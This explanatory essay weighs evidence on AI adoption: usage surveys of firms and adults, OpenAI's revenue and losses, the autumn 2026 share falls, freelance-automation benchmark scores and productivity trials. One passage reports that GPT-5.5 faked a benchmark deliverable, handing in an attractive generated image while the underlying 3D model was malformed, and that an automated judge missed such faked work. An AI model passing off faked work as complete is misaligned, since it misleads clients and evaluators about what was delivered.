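Other surveys of businesses give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product by September 2026. Its data appear to come from Ramp, a company that issues payment cards to businesses, and Ramp's customers are probably keener on new software than the average business.

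Allen compares three surveys from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. A household survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. A survey of executives found that firms employing 78% of the workforce had adopted AI. Allen thinks the biggest reason for the gap is that the surveys count different things. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI, so counting workers gives a higher figure than counting firms.

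Firm size explains part of the gap, but less than Allen suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special supplement to the Census survey from the same winter, weights firms by the number of people they employ. This raises the Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. Most of the remaining gap must come from who answers and what they count as use. Allen suggests that people answering the Census survey may think only of substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to say their firms have adopted AI.

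Most of this use is limited. Among firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer parts of the business. In the household survey, 12% of workers used generative AI at work every day. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Companies do not have to reorganize to use a tool this little, so they could also give it up easily.

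### How often people use chatbots

Public surveys show that use is growing but differ on its level. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University poll which found that 65% of American adults in May 2026 had used an LLM in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. The polling company SSRS (2026) also found 65% in May, but its 52% figure dates from February 2026. If both were right, weekly use would have stayed flat for a year and then grown by a quarter in three months. More likely, the pollsters reached different groups of people and asked their questions differently.

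The Pew Research Center's June 2026 report gave a still lower figure. As Good Morning America summarised it, 49% of adults had ever used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. Anyone who used one last week has used one at some time, so these results cannot all describe the same population. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), from a poll with the research group Epoch AI, put weekly use at 50%. The poll used a panel that Ipsos recruits by postal address, which reduces the risk that keen users volunteer.

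In polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos, the share of US adults who used AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. Pew's figure for daily use is similar, at 24%. Someone who uses a chatbot nearly every day probably has a habit, while a weekly user may still be trying it out. The next results will be hard to compare with these because the October poll's highest option is "5 or more days", as Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) explains.

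People can use AI often without liking what it is doing. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026), from Pew, reports that adults under 50 are more likely than older people to use chatbots, yet young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. In the Elon poll, 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent on LLMs for answers. Developers, too, are using AI more while trusting it less. A drop in public opinion of AI would therefore be weak evidence that people were about to stop using it.

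### What OpenAI earns and spends

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own target, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Fortune (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Annualised revenue scales the sales of a short period up to a year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, writes that OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products. OpenAI would not tell Fortune how it calculates the figure.

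Revenue already received is a firmer number. In the third quarter OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about $2.10 for every dollar it earned. Landymore gives the operating loss as $13.5 billion, presumably before the adjustments, which often exclude costs such as shares given to staff.

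OpenAI's annualised sales can be flat while its quarterly sales grow, because sales rose during the third quarter. If sales stay at $50 billion a year for the whole of the fourth quarter, OpenAI will take in $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter, although its sales rate has not grown since September. The next quarterly result may therefore make the business look healthier than it is.

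Forlini reports that the plateau is partly due to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Competition is also a factor, as Google's latest model is taking market share and Anthropic has done well with business customers. When a customer switches from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI's revenue falls but overall use of LLMs does not. Similarly, if a company cuts its prices by 20% and its customers use 25% more, its revenue stays the same. One vendor's revenue is therefore a poor measure of LLM use, whether that revenue rises or falls.

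Revenue is a better guide to whether the spending will pay off. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI would bring in $250 billion over five years, about 3% of the $8.5 trillion that Gartner estimates the owners of AI infrastructure need through 2030. Many other companies also sell AI, and OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in a year. Even so, reaching $8.5 trillion by 2030 would leave little time for a pause in revenue growth.

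OpenAI also needs outside money in the meantime. According to press reports that Forlini cites, it expects to use $45 billion of cash this year and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation. Someone familiar with its finances told Fortune that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If it can spend all of that and keeps using cash at this year's rate, the money would last nearly three years. Anthropic is in a stronger position. It raised $81 billion when it listed its shares, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and Landymore writes that OpenAI lost more last quarter than Anthropic has in its whole history.

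### The share falls of autumn 2026

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. On 4 December, the day the news about OpenAI's revenue came out, Nvidia fell 8% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat that day and still 45% above their initial offering price.

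Investors explained the November fall to Reuters in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). They doubted that AI companies could keep raising money and that the spending would earn a return, and they feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. In December they also worried about the Senate's questioning of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Almost none of these concerns are about whether people use AI. The closest is OpenAI's flat revenue, which was partly due to customers choosing a rival.

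A share price can fall sharply while a company keeps every one of its customers, because the price depends on profits that investors expect many years from now. In the simplest textbook formula,

$$P = \frac{D}{r - g},$$

where $P$ is the price of a share, $D$ is the profit the company will pay out per share next year, $r$ is the yearly return investors demand and $g$ is the rate at which they expect the payments to grow. If $D$ is $10, $r$ is 9% and $g$ is 5%, the share is worth $250. If investors come to expect growth of 3% instead, it is worth about $167. The price has fallen by a third, although the company's business is still growing. AI companies that lose money have no $D$ yet, so their prices depend even more on guesses about the distant future.

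The Economist reported in August 2024, in an article excerpted by OODA Loop, that the share prices of Western AI companies had dropped 15% in a month. The drop was small, and the companies could still raise as much money as they wanted. Over the following year, the proportion of American firms using AI doubled.

A larger or longer fall could reduce use, most likely through higher prices, since investors now pay part of the cost. To cover its third-quarter costs from customers alone, OpenAI would have to charge them slightly more than twice as much, assuming none of them left. But it would cut research first, because training new models is expensive and existing ones would keep working. Price rises large enough to drive away casual users would probably come later.

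More expensive borrowing can also reduce the use of LLMs by limiting computing capacity. Companies that build data centres with borrowed money have to pay higher interest when lenders become nervous, so they postpone or cancel projects. Users aren't affected at first, but if demand keeps growing, a year or two later AI companies have too few chips to serve everyone. They then lower their usage limits, provide slower answers and keep the best models for the customers who pay most. People would use LLMs less than they wanted to, and someone looking only at the usage figures could mistake this for a loss of interest.

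But a crash can also make computing cheaper. If one AI company fails or cancels its orders, others can get a discount on renting the chips it no longer needs, much as later users got cheap fibre after the dotcom crash. The effect on prices depends on whether demand or capacity shrinks more. The Census figures can't show which is happening, because the latest survey covers the two weeks to 1 November and so ended four days before the worst of the fall.

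### A product that keeps changing

Judgments of LLMs can go out of date within a year because the models improve, a problem that judgments of NFTs made in 2021 did not have. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this problem is. It collects 240 projects that freelancers had already done, mostly bought from people who work through the hiring site Upwork. They include animated advertisements, floor plans, 3D models, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633.

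An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what the freelancer delivered, and three of them vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time.

| When | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
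|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 99 |

The last score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which puts Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21% each. In October 2025, agents often failed in crude ways, such as delivering corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Manus earned only $1,720 of the roughly $144,000 the projects were worth. It was correct to conclude then that AI could not replace a freelancer, but that conclusion was out of date within about a year.

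Some of the gain comes from a better setup. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that each agent in the summer tests got up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work before it was handed in. The Center also tried replacing the human judges with an automated one, but it gave the newest models two to three times the score that people did, in part because it could not use the software well enough to detect faked work. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while the 3D model behind it was malformed.

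A rate of 41.3% is also worth less to a client than it sounds, because the client doesn't know in advance which projects will pass. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. Suppose a client spends that much on the AI first and hires a freelancer whenever the result is unacceptable. For an average project the expected cost is

$$150 + 0.587 \times 633 \approx \$522,$$

which saves about a sixth of the freelancer's price. For the median project it is $267, a third more than simply paying the freelancer $200. The AI is worth trying first only on projects that cost more than about $363. This calculation is unkind to the AI, which will often spend less than its limit, but it also leaves out the client's time in checking the work. It assumes that expensive projects are as likely to pass as cheap ones, which is not far-fetched, since the Center found that agents did no worse on projects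 that took people longer.

The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, so even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could do every remote job. Epoch AI has tested models on some of what the index omits, including planning research projects, by giving them its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65% on average in October. A month later, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task. Hong and colleagues think benchmark scores are higher than models' economic effects would suggest because test makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the test.

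### Benefit and waste

In the best-known trial of AI and productivity, programmers took 19% longer to do tasks when they could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation METR, recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed that it had made them 20% faster. This gives reason to doubt testimony about AI's benefits, including from programmers who say that Claude Code has transformed their work.

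But the trial used the tools of early 2025, on code that its 16 participants knew unusually well. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't show whether either group beat an unaided programmer. The gain from the newer model was large, but this was one task in a field where LLMs are strong.

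Whole companies report much smaller effects. About nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or less than half a percent a year. Census Bureau figures also show little effect on jobs. According to Tabarrok, in the winter of 2025 to 2026, 2.3% of firms said that AI had increased their employment, 2.0% that it had reduced it and 95.7% that it had made no difference. Much larger effects would be surprising from 1.5 hours of use a week.

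The strongest evidence of waste is how many projects companies abandon. In a 2025 survey of about 1,000 companies in North America and Europe by the research firm S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. Sceptics can fairly attribute this to managers buying AI for fear of missing out.

A high abandonment rate does not always mean waste, however. A company that tries ten cheap projects and keeps the two that work has abandoned 80% of them, but it may have done better than one that spent three years planning a single project. The survey counted only projects, not what the failures cost or what the survivors earn, which is not enough to tell these cases apart. The 17% and the 42% come from years when the best agents could do almost none of the freelance work that Fable 5.2 now does, so some of those companies gave up on tasks that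 a later model could have handled.
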